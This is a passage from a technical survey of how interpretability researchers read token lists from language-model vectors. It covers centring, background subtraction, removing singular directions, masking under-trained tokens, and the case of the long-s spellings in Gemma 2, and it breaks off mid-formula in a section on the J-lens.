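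In GPT-Neo, centring the token rows stops them from pointing in nearly the same direction, but the token with the longest row still ranks first by dot product for every input. Centring doesn't correct a dot-product ranking, so the greater spread in direction can be misleading.

Centring the rows does change cosines. In the toy model, the cosine between v and the row of " attRot" falls from 0.78 to 0.28. Centring also changes the matrix's singular vectors, because the first singular vector can point mostly along the mean row when the rows aren't centred. A paper that uses cosines or singular vectors should therefore state whether it centred the rows.

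### Subtracting a background

Subtracting the mean row removes an average over tokens. Subtracting a background removes an average over inputs, and this does change the ranking:

score′(t) = w_t · v − (average of w_t · v over the background inputs) = w_t · (v − v̄)

Here v̄ is the average background vector, and for a logit lens both v and v̄ are taken after normalization. The subtraction removes the part of a token's score that doesn't depend on the input, including constants such as w_t · β. It works well against frequent words and against under-trained tokens that score high for every vector in a layer.

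Subtracting a background average, like taking any difference between activations, removes the low average score that keeps under-trained tokens off the list of top tokens. Suppose such a token scores −6 on average and −3 on the vector of interest, while a relevant word scores 4 on average and 6 on that vector. After the subtraction, the under-trained token scores 3 and the relevant word scores only 2. A background correction therefore often needs a mask for under-trained tokens as well.

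Dividing by each token's standard deviation over the background can help:

z(t) = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 3 for the under-trained token's scores and 1 for the relevant word's, their z-values are 1 and 2, and the word ranks above the token again. But dividing by the standard deviation only helps when the noisy token's scores vary more than the others'. Tokens with almost constant scores get unreliable z-values, because the division magnifies tiny differences.

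The result also depends on the choice of background. If all the background texts are about medicine, the subtraction will remove medical words from the list for a medical text. For a direction from the weights, the background has to consist of other neurons or features, which may share the property the researcher is looking for.

### Comparing two matched inputs

A matched pair is a narrower background. The researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and projects the difference:

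score′(t) = w_t · (v_A − v_B)

Subtracting one vector from the other cancels everything they have in common, including the effects of grammar, length and position. Shared content also cancels, so this pair can't be used to test whether the model represents capital cities. Unrelated variation in the two vectors remains. The order of subtraction is arbitrary, so both ends of the ranking need checking for blocks of under-trained tokens.

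A researcher can also compare two tokens on the same vector. The score is then (w_A − w_B) · v, and no under-trained token can interfere because the researcher chooses both tokens. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) use such differences in *Sparse Readout Prism*. For "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 higher than "insect". They split this difference into contributions from features learned from the token rows, and the largest ones concern software defects. All contributions add up to 20.43, and the remaining −0.06 is unexplained. But such a comparison can't reveal a concept the researcher did not think of in advance.

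### Removing leading singular directions

Let q₁, q₂, … be the unembedding matrix's singular directions in the residual stream, with the largest singular value first. Removing the first k of them from the vector changes the scores to

score′(t) = w_t · v − Σ (w_t · q_i)(q_i · v), with the sum running over i = 1, …, k

Here the subtracted amount differs from token to token, so the ranking can change. In the Llama 2 models, one singular value is much larger than the others. Cancedda (2024) notes in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that a row's coordinate along the corresponding direction closely reflects the token's frequency. Removing that direction should therefore mainly reduce differences between frequent and rare tokens.

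If the direction shared by under-trained tokens lies along q₁, removing q₁ takes away their advantage when the vector points the same way. When the vector points the opposite way, as final vectors from ordinary text do, removing q₁ takes away their penalty, so they can rank higher. In both cases, the part of each row outside the removed directions keeps its effect.

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons of the correction at several strengths. They projected neurons' output weights after removing 0, 1, 4 or 8 of the matrix's leading directions, then looked up the frequency ranks of the 16 highest-scoring tokens, where a lower rank means a more frequent token. In their 405-million-parameter model, they compared the neurons with the strongest link between input and output weights against three control groups. With nothing removed,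 the median rank was 9,249 for these neurons and between 11,033 and 12,159 for the controls. The gap narrowed as they removed more directions, so the preference for frequent tokens depends partly on a few leading directions.

Oh and colleagues also found that the vectors typically kept 99.9 to 100 percent of their length after one direction was removed. A vector that keeps 99.9 percent can still have lost a component equal to 4.5 percent of its original length, because the squares of perpendicular components add up to the square of the total length. That small component can affect many scores if the token rows are long in the same direction, so the remaining length doesn't show how much a list will change.

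EmbedFilter removes directions from both ends of the order. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, wanted to improve text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar systems compare to find related texts. They noticed that the logit lens decodes such vectors mostly to frequent, uninformative tokens. From token frequencies they constructed an "average token" vector, removed one singular direction at a time, and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The changes were largest for the directions with the largest and the smallest singular values. EmbedFilter keeps only those in between:

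v′ = Q Qᵀ v

where the columns of Q are the directions it keeps, for example half of them. They print the top six tokens before and after filtering for a paragraph about the logit lens itself:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | "G", "We", a quotation mark, "The", a quotation mark with a line break, "I" | "Language", "Lens", "anguage", "eca", "agination", " Language" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | " the", a comma, " a", a quotation mark, " in", " that" | " activations", " neur", "ambre", " viewpoints", " representations", "sole" |
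| Mistral 7B | a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket, "and" | "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden", "lens", "activ" |

The filtered lists are clearly more informative about the text, but fragments now fill some of the places that frequent tokens held. "agination" may come from "imagine", which occurs in the paragraph, but "eca" and "ambre" have no obvious connection to it. Wu and colleagues did not check whether any of these tokens are under-trained. One paragraph is also too little text to show how often the filter brings up unrelated fragments.

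Their benchmark results are more extensive. On 49 datasets, keeping the middle half of the directions raised the average score of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 50.07 to 54.57. Removing only the directions with the largest singular values, as is usually advised, lowered the score to 47.53, while removing only those with the smallest raised it to 53.19. However, the benchmark tests how well embeddings capture similarities between texts, so these scores don't measure how well a token list describes a vector.

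### Signal that a filter can delete

Removing the smallest singular directions can disturb a model's predictions, even though a change along them moves the logits very little. Xu tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,024 texts, Xu replaced the final vector's component in the smallest 5 percent of directions with the average over other texts, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, and it also raised the loss several times as much.

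This is because predictions depend on differences between a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between "cup" and "glass" can reverse the model's choice, while a large shift common to both has no effect. Xu found that the rows of the two most probable tokens differ unusually strongly along the smallest directions. Most of this difference is common to probable tokens in general, and a smaller part comes from the particular text. But the change along the smallest directions altered the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

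This doesn't contradict the EmbedFilter results, because a direction that helps to choose between "cup" and "glass" may be useless for finding texts on the same subject. Removing the smallest directions may be acceptable when a token list should show a general topic, but not when it should show which of two similar words the model is more likely to produce. Xu did not test any interpretability methods, so these consequences for token lists are an inference.

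The same directions have another function in earlier layers. Cancedda split the singular directions of Llama 2 into 20 bands and filtered some of them out while the model ran. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the fourth layer writes a very large vector at the first position of every text, almost entirely within the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values. This vector creates an attention sink, a position that attention heads can attend to when there is nothing useful to copy. When Cancedda removed this band early in the model, the loss rose sharply and the generated text became repetitive. A filter that kept the band but removed 25 percent of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

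To check whether attention sinks explained the sharp rise in loss, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts at the same position. This left the first position intact, because its vector is identical in every text, and the rise disappeared. Filtering vectors only to read them doesn't disturb the model this way. But a token list for the first position will miss most of what the vector contains, with or without the filter, since the filtered directions barely affect the token scores.

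Removing the bonus for frequent tokens also has a drawback. Macocco and colleagues' experiments showed that the outlier dimensions behind much of this bonus help models predict correctly. An earlier version of their paper, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), also lists tokens, such as " York" and " States", that the models still predict from the same texts without these dimensions. Removing the dimensions would therefore change the frequent words in a list much more than specific ones like these.

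Masking tokens by their appearance can also delete signal. When Qwen3.6-27B reads a pun, a line of poetry or another ambiguous text, the J-lens often returns Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean"), which look like noise to an English-speaking reader. Steering the model away from these phrases' directions made it recognize puns and wordplay less often, while steering it away from a random token's direction had little or no effect. For "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but after steering it listed the health benefits of eggs. Some Chinese phrases in other vocabularies, such as the gambling phrases in gpt-oss, do seem to be under-trained.

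The evidence has a gap, because removing the component along these directions generally had no effect. Only pushing the vector further in the opposite direction had an effect, possibly because the J-lens directions only roughly match the ones the model uses. Still, the result is a good reason not to mask tokens just because they are in another language. A mask based on the rows and on training counts would keep such phrases if the model has learned them well.

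The language of the listed tokens can also depend on the lens. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same vectors. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language did so for at most 10 percent of prompts. For Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses gave different top tokens for up to 87 percent of prompts. Masking under-trained tokens can't correct this, because well-trained tokens of either language can be at the top.

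### A sensitivity test

No published comparison seems to isolate how masking under-trained tokens affects a study's conclusions. Oh and colleagues' comparison concerns singular directions, and the lists from EmbedFilter cover one paragraph. Katz and colleagues show lists before and after rescaling short vectors, but the rescaling also reduced the number of non-English tokens in GPT-2 XL. A researcher who wants to know whether a result depends on under-trained tokens therefore has to test it.

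The test runs the same analysis with four masks:

- no mask
- a strict mask, containing only tokens with strong evidence of under-training
- a loose mask, containing all suspects
- a random mask of the same size as the strict one, and ideally a second one to match the loose mask

For Gemma 2B, the strict mask could contain the 3,161 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed, and the loose mask could contain all 5,117 that they tested, plus reserved and unreachable entries.

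If the strict mask removes three tokens from each top-20 list, a random mask of 3,161 tokens is a weak control because it would leave most lists unchanged. A better control removes three randomly chosen tokens from each list and fills their places in the same way, which shows how much the results change when any three tokens are replaced.

When masking is the only correction, comparing the token lists before and after adds little, because a mask that removes m of k tokens always leaves the two lists with k − m tokens in common. Comparing the labels that people or language models give to the lists is more informative. The labeller should not know which mask produced a list, and should label some unmasked lists twice. If 10 percent of labels change between two labellings of the same list and 12 percent change after masking, the mask has had little effect on the labels. If 40 percent change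 after masking but only 15 percent change after random tokens are removed, many labels depended on the masked tokens.

The most important comparison is of the study's main result, such as the share of neurons with a recognizable meaning, before and after masking. The random baseline vectors need the same mask as the real neurons. If masking raised the share from 40 to 50 percent for real neurons and from 15 to 25 percent for random vectors, the gap would still be 25 points, so the higher share would not be stronger evidence that the neurons carry meaning.

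If the number barely changes under any mask, the conclusion doesn't depend on under-trained tokens. If it changes under the strict mask but not under the control, the conclusion does depend on them. A further change under the loose mask points to the doubtful tokens, which the researcher can then examine one by one. The same procedure works for other corrections. For example, the researcher can remove 0, 1, 4 and 8 directions, and remove the same numbers of random directions as a control.

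A mask changes only what the reader sees, so the last step is to intervene on the vector. Suppose a reader would label a feature "medicine" from its token list before masking and "law" afterwards. Adding the vector to the residual stream and checking whether the model favours medical or legal words can support one label over the other. The controls are vectors of the same length, preferably with the covariance of real activations. Xu's results show that the effect should be measured by the change in predicted probabilities or loss, not by how far the logits move.

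The researcher can also split the vector into a part along the shared untrained direction u and a remainder:

v = ((v · u) / ‖u‖²) u + remainder

If the remainder alone produces the same effect as the whole vector, and the part along u has no more effect than random changes, the under-trained tokens in the list were probably noise. If the part along u has an effect of its own, it may have a function that the tokens don't describe, such as changing how much probability the model gives to frequent words.

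A failed intervention on a token's direction doesn't prove that the token is noise. When Qwen3.6-27B computes a least common multiple, the J-lens returns "gcd" (greatest common divisor). Intervening on the J-lens direction for "gcd" did not show a causal role. But changing the model's internal value for the greatest common divisor of 27 and 90 from 9 to 3 changed its answer from 270 to 810, which is the product of 27 and 90 divided by 3. The token had therefore correctly indicated part of the computation.

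### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a token list only if they can reconstruct how it came about. A paper that relies on such lists should give:

- the exact model and tokenizer, which matrix it projected onto, and whether the input and output embeddings are tied
- how it normalized the vectors, and whether it included the learned gain and any constant for each token
- for a tuned lens or J-lens, the language, source and amount of text used to fit it
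- the rule behind the mask, the number of masked tokens, and the full mask as a file
- the share of masked tokens in the original lists, next to the share for baseline vectors
- every other correction with its settings, such as the background texts, the number of removed directions, and whether it centred the rows first
- the original lists for all examples it shows, and how it chose those examples
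- the headline number with no mask, a strict mask, a loose mask and a random one
- the results of interventions, including those that had no effect

Most of this takes little extra work. For many open models, a researcher can start from Land and Bartolo's published results. The original token lists are the most useful thing to keep because, if they go well beyond the top 20, anyone who has them can try a different mask later without running the model again.

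## Checking readings of weights and learned features

Training keeps the scores of under-trained tokens low for final vectors from ordinary text, but not for directions taken from a weight matrix, so these tokens can rank near the top or the bottom for such directions. The best published example to check is from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, where several of the main directions in the output matrix return eighteenth-century English spellings such as " myſelf" and " Monfieur".

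### Old spellings in Gemma 2's output matrix

Miyashita, who proposed the Weighted Projection Score, splits the output matrices of three models into singular directions and, for each of the first 30 directions, lists the 20 tokens with the highest values in U, the factor with one row per token. Miyashita treats each list as the words the model most readily picks when its final vector points in that direction, and uses the lists to infer what text the model was trained on.

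In Gemma 2 2B, words with the long s lead the lists for the first, fifth and sixth directions. The long s (ſ) is a form of the letter that printers used before the nineteenth century. The tokens include " itſelf", " Theſe", " purpoſe", " Jefus" and " Efq" (for "Esq"). Miyashita also computes a coherence score for each list, the average cosine similarity between the output rows of all pairs of its tokens. The score is about 0.88 for these three directions, the highest in any of the three models. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training text included many digitized historical documents, which have a dominant influence on the directions in the matrix.

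Under-training could explain the same lists. Land and Bartolo found many under-trained tokens with a long s, such as the German " müſſen" ("must"), in the first generation of Gemma models, which has the same vocabulary as Gemma 2. If the English long-s tokens in Gemma 2 are also under-trained, old books were common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model, which would be nearly the opposite of Miyashita's conclusion.

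Both explanations assume that the tokenizer's text contained old books, because " myſelf" would otherwise not have its own token. The spellings suggest that many of these books were scanned, since scanning software often mistakes ſ for f and several vocabulary entries contain an ordinary f, including " Majefty", " Jefus" and " Monfieur". Miyashita prints all the words with an f and describes it as a stand-in for ſ, but these entries are actually spelled with an f. It is unknown how much of this text the model itself was trained on. Google's *Model Page* (2024) describes the training data as text from "a wide variety of sources", which is too general to settle the question.

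The findings on the first Gemma models can't settle this for Gemma 2, because models with the same vocabulary can have very different under-trained tokens. The closest thing to a token report for Gemma 2 comes from Wu and colleagues. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B failed to repeat 984 of the 2,000 tokens that Land and Bartolo's measure ranks as most suspicious, and the number for the 9-billion-parameter version was 983. Wu and colleagues don't list the failed tokens, so long-s words may or may not be among them, and the under-training explanation is untested for this model.

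### What the coherence score measures

A high coherence score shows that rows point in nearly the same direction, but not why. Suppose each row consists of a shared part of length a and a remainder of length ρ, and the remainders are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. The cosine similarity between any two rows is then

cosine = a² / (a² + ρ²)

A value of 0.88 means that the remainder is about 37 percent as long as the shared part. The shared part could be something the model learned about old books, such as that one long-s word makes others more likely, but it could just as easily be the shared untrained direction.

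The meanings of the words slightly favour the second explanation. " Jefus", " purpoſe" and " Houſe" occur in very different sentences, so their rows should differ a lot if they are well trained. But a model trained on many old books also has to learn that these words are extremely unlikely in modern text, and this could outweigh the differences in meaning.

The score also needs a baseline, because in the small GPT-Neo model, where all rows point in nearly the same direction, an arbitrary list of tokens would score higher than Gemma's long-s words. The rows of Gemma 2 2B are less closely aligned, since the list for its nineteenth direction has a coherence of only 0.16. The long-s rows therefore seem to form a tight group that stands out from the rest of the matrix. Comparing their coherence with that of 20 randomly chosen tokens, and with that of the top 20 tokens for random directions, would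 show how much they stand out.

The three directions are also not independent findings. Miyashita's detailed tables list the top 15 tokens for each direction, and six tokens appear in all three lists: " myſelf", " itſelf", " Monfieur", " Jefus", " Anſ" and " Reſ". A single tight group of tokens can produce this overlap if its shared direction has a large component along each of the three singular directions.

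The top tokens along a direction don't necessarily account for much of it. The square of a singular value is the sum of the squared coordinates of all rows along that direction. Gemma's first singular value is 409.66, so the sum is about 167,800, which corresponds to a typical coordinate of 0.81 across 256,000 tokens. If the vocabulary had 1,000 long-s tokens, each with a coordinate three times as large, they would contribute about 5,900, or 3.5 percent of the total. Unless there are many thousands of such tokens, the rest of the vocabulary determines the first direction, and the long-s tokens just lie at one end of it.

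Long-s tokens could have more influence on the fifth direction. Its singular value is 61.39, so the squared coordinates along it add up to about 3,770, and 1,000 tokens with a coordinate of 1 would account for 27 percent of that.

### The sign of a singular direction

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. If a column of U and its matching direction in the residual stream both change sign, the product of the matrices stays the same. Software can return either version, and the sign it returns determines which tokens rank at the top.

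In the five-token model from the first section, the first singular direction gives these coordinates:

| Token | One sign | The other sign |
|---|---|---|
| " piano" | 1.47 | −1.47 |
| " violin" | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| " the" | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| " attRot" | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| " river" | −1.03 | 1.03 |

The top two tokens are " piano" and " violin" with one sign, and " river" and " attRot" with the other. A reader who saw the first pair would call this the direction for musical instruments. Miyashita's code takes the highest values for whichever sign the software returns, and the paper does not report the tokens at the other end of the list.

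The problem is worse for the first direction when a matrix's rows all share a large component. Miyashita did not centre the rows, and Gemma's first singular value is almost four times its second, so the first direction probably lies close to the mean row. Nearly all tokens would then have coordinates with the same sign. The top tokens are those with the most of the common component if the software returns these coordinates as positive, and those with the least if it returns them as negative, because −0.1 is higher than −0.8. So the long-s words could be either the most or the least typical rows along this direction.

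Under-training could produce both results. Rows that training has pushed far in a common direction would have the largest coordinates, while rows that stayed close to zero would have the smallest. Printing the column's average sign and both ends of the list would at least show which case applies.

Even when the sign is known, the top tokens are words the model readily produces only if final vectors from real text point towards that end of the direction. If these vectors nearly always point the other way, the top tokens are the ones the model suppresses most. A researcher can check this by running the model on ordinary text and recording each final vector's coordinate along the direction.

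### Checks that could decide between the explanations

The two explanations predict different results for several inexpensive tests:

| Test on Gemma 2 2B | If training included enough long-s text | If the long-s tokens are under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between long-s rows and the rows of reserved entries | clearly lower than between reserved entries | about as high as between reserved entries |
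| Nearest rows to " myſelf", after centring | " myself" and related words | long-s words of any meaning, reserved entries, other rare strings |
| Probability of " myſelf" where it comes next in an old text | often substantial | close to zero |
| Repetition test on long-s tokens and on ordinary rare words | similar results | many more long-s tokens fail |

The third test is the most direct because it measures whether the model has learned when to predict the token. The preceding text should contain other long-s words, so that the model can recognize the spelling, but not " myſelf", which the model could copy. A few hundred passages from scanned books would be enough for a first answer.

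The results may well fall between the two columns. The row for a token that appeared a few hundred times in training could be partly informative and still share much of its direction with the rows for unused tokens. Long-s tokens may also differ in how often they appeared in training. For example, " Monfieur" may be common in old translations from French, whereas "ſche" is a German fragment that the tokenizer may usually absorb into longer tokens.

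Even if the tokens were well trained, that would not prove that the training data contained much historical text. According to Google, the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Suppose one in 10,000 of them came from long-s books, and one in 10,000 of those was " myſelf". Then " myſelf" would have been the correct next token about 20,000 times during training. A coherent group of rows is therefore weak evidence about how much historical text the training data contained, whichever explanation is right.

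Miyashita also suggests that Gemma's few dominant directions may make its output easier to control. The paper supports this with the singular values and coherence scores but does not change any vectors. Moving the final vector along the first direction, both ways and by realistic amounts, would test the idea. If the model then writes " myſelf" in modern sentences, or if nothing useful changes, a dominant direction gives little useful control over the output.

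### Korean characters and withheld words in Qwen

Miyashita applies the same reasoning to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its most coherent lists consist of characters from Hangul, the Korean script, and have coherence scores between 0.62 and 0.66. The characters have little meaning in common. Miyashita infers that Qwen's training data included a large volume of Korean text, but that training did not organize the rows for its tokens by meaning.

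Under-training is at least as plausible an explanation. Land and Bartolo report that the tokens Alibaba added to Qwen's inherited vocabulary include Korean characters that are typographically valid but never occur in normal text, such as "읤". Such characters would have similar rows despite being unrelated in meaning, as Miyashita describes. The lists would then reflect characters that the model rarely or never saw. Miyashita does not print the Korean tokens, so readers can't tell whether they are rare or common syllables.

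Miyashita's own section on glitch tokens contains the same idea. Miyashita reports that a large group of Qwen tokens, including Thai words, Arabic diacritics and isolated Chinese characters, have almost identical, very low Weighted Projection Scores, and suggests that tokens absent from the training data all point in the same "garbage" direction. But Miyashita does not discuss whether this could also explain the coherent lists. Low scores identify only short rows, so the group would not include under-trained Korean characters with longer rows.

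The tokens listed for some other Qwen directions include words that Miyashita considers too inappropriate to publish. Miyashita argues that these words must have been over-represented in the training data, because they appear in directions with substantial singular values. However, a direction's singular value depends on the coordinates of all 151,936 rows, not on how often the 20 tokens at one end occur in the training data. Rare tokens can have long rows, which give them large coordinates.

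Offensive words can also enter a vocabulary through the tokenizer's data and then hardly occur in training. Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in OpenAI's GPT-4o that apparently come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. In gpt-oss, Chinese gambling phrases have some of the shortest output rows. The words in Qwen may also have been rare in training, or they may have been frequent. Counts from the training data would show which. Without those counts, the obvious first checks are the repetition test and the distance to reserved entries.

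Miyashita's strongest argument about the source of these words is that they appear in both the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Miyashita concludes that the problem originates in pretraining and that later training does not remove it. This conclusion about timing is reasonable, but under-trained rows would also persist, because a token that hardly occurs in the later training data receives only weak updates. The comparison therefore can't show whether the words were frequent in pretraining or nearly absent from it.

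Other Qwen models do have many suspect tokens. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the 2,000 tokens that Wu and colleagues tested with Land and Bartolo's ranking were glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues count 29,451 glitch tokens in the newer Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86 percent of its vocabulary. However, their broader definition also covers fragments such as "rastructure", which a reader of a token list would easily recognize as part of "infrastructure".

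### The same old spellings in feature lists

Gemma 2's long-s words also appear in lists for learned features. Neuronpedia, a website with a dashboard for each feature, shows the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most and the ten it lowers most, with a short description written by a language model. One layer-0 feature in Gemma 2 2B has the description "source code". The ten tokens it raises most are all old spellings, from " itſelf" (score 1.75) to " Monfieur" (1.51), and the ten it lowers most are punctuation marks and white space.

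This feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its vectors. The feature's description does not mention old spellings, presumably because the labelling model worked from texts that activate the feature. A labeller working from the token list could easily have written "archaic English". That description would almost certainly be wrong about when the feature activates, since 1.8 percent of the tokens in Neuronpedia's sample of modern text activate it.

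The tokens a feature lowers most can be more informative than those it raises most. For a layer-1 feature described as "in", nine of the ten most raised tokens on Neuronpedia are old spellings. The ten most lowered tokens include " terms", "Terms", " termes" and " términos", which fit the phrase "in terms of" and its French and Spanish equivalents.

Perhaps more often, only the positive list makes sense. For example, a sparse-autoencoder feature on Neuronpedia, from layer 12 in the middle of the model, responds to the word "me". It raises " Me", " me", " I" and " Myself", which support that description, and lowers ten old spellings. An autoencoder feature's sign is meaningful because its activity is never negative, so its two lists can't be swapped the way a singular direction's can. The strange negative list therefore doesn't undermine the positive one.

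A negative list of this kind can be arithmetically correct and still show nothing about what the feature does. If a token already has a probability of one in a hundred million, lowering its logit by 1.5 has no practical effect, whether the token is under-trained or just very unlikely in modern text.

In two further features from layer 0, both described as "names", the old spellings move together, as they would if they shared a direction. Neuronpedia's dashboard for the first feature lists old spellings as the ten most raised tokens, with scores of about 1.2. The dashboard for the second lists them as the ten most lowered, with scores between −1.75 and −2.13.

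The pattern also appears in later layers, where the logit lens is more reliable. For a layer-20 feature that raises " de", the tokens that Neuronpedia lists as lowered most include nine long-s words and " avoient", an old spelling of the French "avaient". The same list for a layer-24 feature for French names is still mostly long-s words. Features in the larger Gemma 2 9B have similar lists.

These dashboards were chosen because they contain old spellings, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Measuring how often these words recur across all features in a layer would show that, and the same measurement on random vectors with the covariance of that layer's activations would give a baseline.

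The lists give mixed evidence on the dispute about Gemma's training data. Neuronpedia shows the code fragments "RegressionTest" and "propOrder" among long-s words at the negative end of a layer-9 feature, and "ValueStyle" and "parsedMessage" in the same position in Gemma 2 9B. Code identifiers and old books have little in common except that both can produce tokens that are rare in training, so finding them together favours the under-training explanation. However, the layer-1 feature for "in" has old spellings at one end and code fragments such as "AutoScaleMode" at the other, which suggests that these tokens don't all share one direction.

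The tokens " avoient" and " Shakspeare", another old spelling in the layer-24 list, contain no misread or archaic letters. They could be in the group because the model learned to associate them with old books, or because they were rare for the same reason as the other tokens.

Comparing the opposite ends of the lists doesn't settle the question either. For a layer-0 feature described as "locations", Neuronpedia shows ten old spellings as the most lowered tokens and very common tokens, including a comma and " and", among the most raised. Such a list could reflect a general contrast between frequent and rare tokens, and a rare token can be well trained.

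Masking every token that contains ſ would remove " itſelf" but leave " Majefty", " Jefus" and " Monfieur", which are three of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the "source code" feature. Keeping only tokens written in ordinary Latin letters would leave them too. A rule based on the token rows would treat both spellings alike.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

A list of ten or twenty tokens uses only a tiny part of a projection. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) examined the scores of all 50,257 tokens for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most distributions looked roughly normal, with a few outliers that often formed an interpretable group. For example, one feature raised words related to statistics, but the tokens it lowered most made no sense. Bloom and Lin report that the lists of most lowered tokens are often uninterpretable and that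 few features have interpretable tokens at both ends.

They sorted the features by three statistics: standard deviation, kurtosis and skewness, which measures whether one tail of the distribution is longer than the other. Features with low standard deviation and very high kurtosis raise a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets. Other features raise a whole class of tokens, such as digits or verbs in a particular form. "Partition features" split the vocabulary into two large groups by whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter.

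A block of under-trained tokens can change these statistics even when no interpretable group of tokens is involved. Adding 250 under-trained tokens that all score 4 to 50,000 scores from a standard normal distribution raises the skewness from 0 to about 0.23 and the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 0.67. If the feature points the opposite way and the block scores −4, the skewness becomes about −0.23. Bloom and Lin selected the 5,000 features with the highest skewness for much of their analysis and mention no filter for under-trained tokens. Recomputing the statistics without these tokens would show whether the selection changes.

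Examining the scores of all tokens can also correct a misleading list of top tokens. Judging by its top tokens, feature 89 seemed to raise tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When Bloom and Lin compared the distribution of scores for tokens in capitals with the distribution for all other tokens, they found that the feature raises capitalized tokens of many kinds. A few under-trained tokens among the top scores would hardly change this comparison, though they could change a reading of the top ten.

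To search for such groups automatically, they adapted a method from genetics into token set enrichment analysis. The researcher defines a set of tokens, such as all past participles. The method goes down a feature's ranking of tokens, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. If the total moves far from zero, the set is concentrated near one end of the ranking.

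The first section's toy ranking was " piano", " violin", " the", " attRot", " river". If the set is " piano" and " violin", a running total down the ranking adds 1/2 for each token in the set and subtracts 1/3 for each of the others. The total rises to 1 after " violin" and returns to 0 at the end. If the set is " attRot" and " river", the total falls to −1 after " the" and then returns to 0.

Under-trained tokens could be one of the token sets, which would give every feature a noise score based on its whole ranking of tokens. The baseline for this score would have to come from random vectors with realistic covariance, because shuffling the tokens would ignore that under-trained ones tend to rise and fall in the ranking together.

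Bloom and Lin did not calculate such a baseline, saying that this level of rigour was not yet appropriate for their analysis. They noticed that some sets scored higher than others across many features, and shared directions could be one reason. The method also finds only sets that the researcher thought to test. Sets can overlap, and one feature scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs because many words are both.

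A high enrichment score can suggest the wrong concept. Feature 2896 scored highly for common boys' names, but Bloom and Lin found that it was not a name feature. It raises the logits of titles such as "Mr" along with some names, the tokens it lowers most relate to women, and it often responds to punctuation after "he" or "his". They checked this against activating texts and prompt variations, but did not systematically intervene on features to test their readings. They caution that a feature's direct effect on the logits is only part of its effect on the model.

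### Neuron readings and the rule of four

The older practice of reading single neurons has a different weakness. Geva and colleagues asked people to find patterns shared by at least four of a neuron's top 30 tokens. The rule tolerates a lot of scattered noise, because a list with four related words passes even if the other 26 tokens are meaningless fragments.

The rule fails when the noise tokens share a visible pattern. Four long-s words in a list would qualify as "archaic spelling", and four unused Korean characters as "Korean". Names also formed patterns in WikiLM's random lists. A random baseline is therefore essential for a model such as Gemma 2, and researchers should record which patterns it produces and how many. If "archaic spelling" is common in the lists for random vectors, finding it in a neuron's list is not evidence that the neuron represents old texts.

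## Checking readings of activations, layer by layer

Training keeps the scores of under-trained tokens low for final-layer vectors, but not necessarily for activations from the same text at an early layer, such as layer 5. A token list from an early layer therefore needs more checking than one from a layer near the output, and the checks depend on what a researcher concludes from the list.

### Why early layers return fragments

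The logit lens often returns word fragments in early layers, for at least two possible reasons. The layer may store its information in coordinates that don't match the unembedding matrix, or certain tokens may rank at the top because of their rows in that matrix, whatever the vector contains.

In the five-token model from the first section, the final vector (7, 5, 1) gave " piano" and " violin". Suppose an early layer holds the same information but stores every vector (x, y, z) as (z, −y, x). The early vector is then (1, −5, 7), which normalizes to (0.2, −1.0, 1.4).

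| Correction | Top two tokens |
|---|---|
| none | " attRot" (1.9), " river" (0.7) |
| mask " attRot" | " river" (0.7), " the" (0.3) |
| restore the coordinates | " piano" (2.6), " violin" (2.3) |

Here the mask only replaces one irrelevant token with another. In a real model, the two causes can also act together. If the coordinates are wrong, the vector is close to random relative to the matrix, so the lengths and shared directions of the matrix's rows determine which tokens fill the list.

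Three checks at a given layer help to separate the causes:

| Check | Different coordinates | Rows that win regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Compare lists for unrelated texts | fragments mostly change with the text | the same tokens keep returning |
| Mask the under-trained tokens | the remaining tokens still make no sense | the remaining tokens fit the text |
| Use a lens with a correction for each layer | tokens start to fit the text | the same tokens can stay at the top |

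An early layer may also contain little that any single word describes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that even the J-lens is noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The J-lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers, so uncorrected changes can't fully explain this result. But the correction averages first-order effects and may be a poor approximation across so many layers.

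### How a lens can drop the penalty on under-trained tokens

If the final normalization only rescales, the J-lens ranks tokens by

(J_ℓᵀ w_t) · h_ℓ

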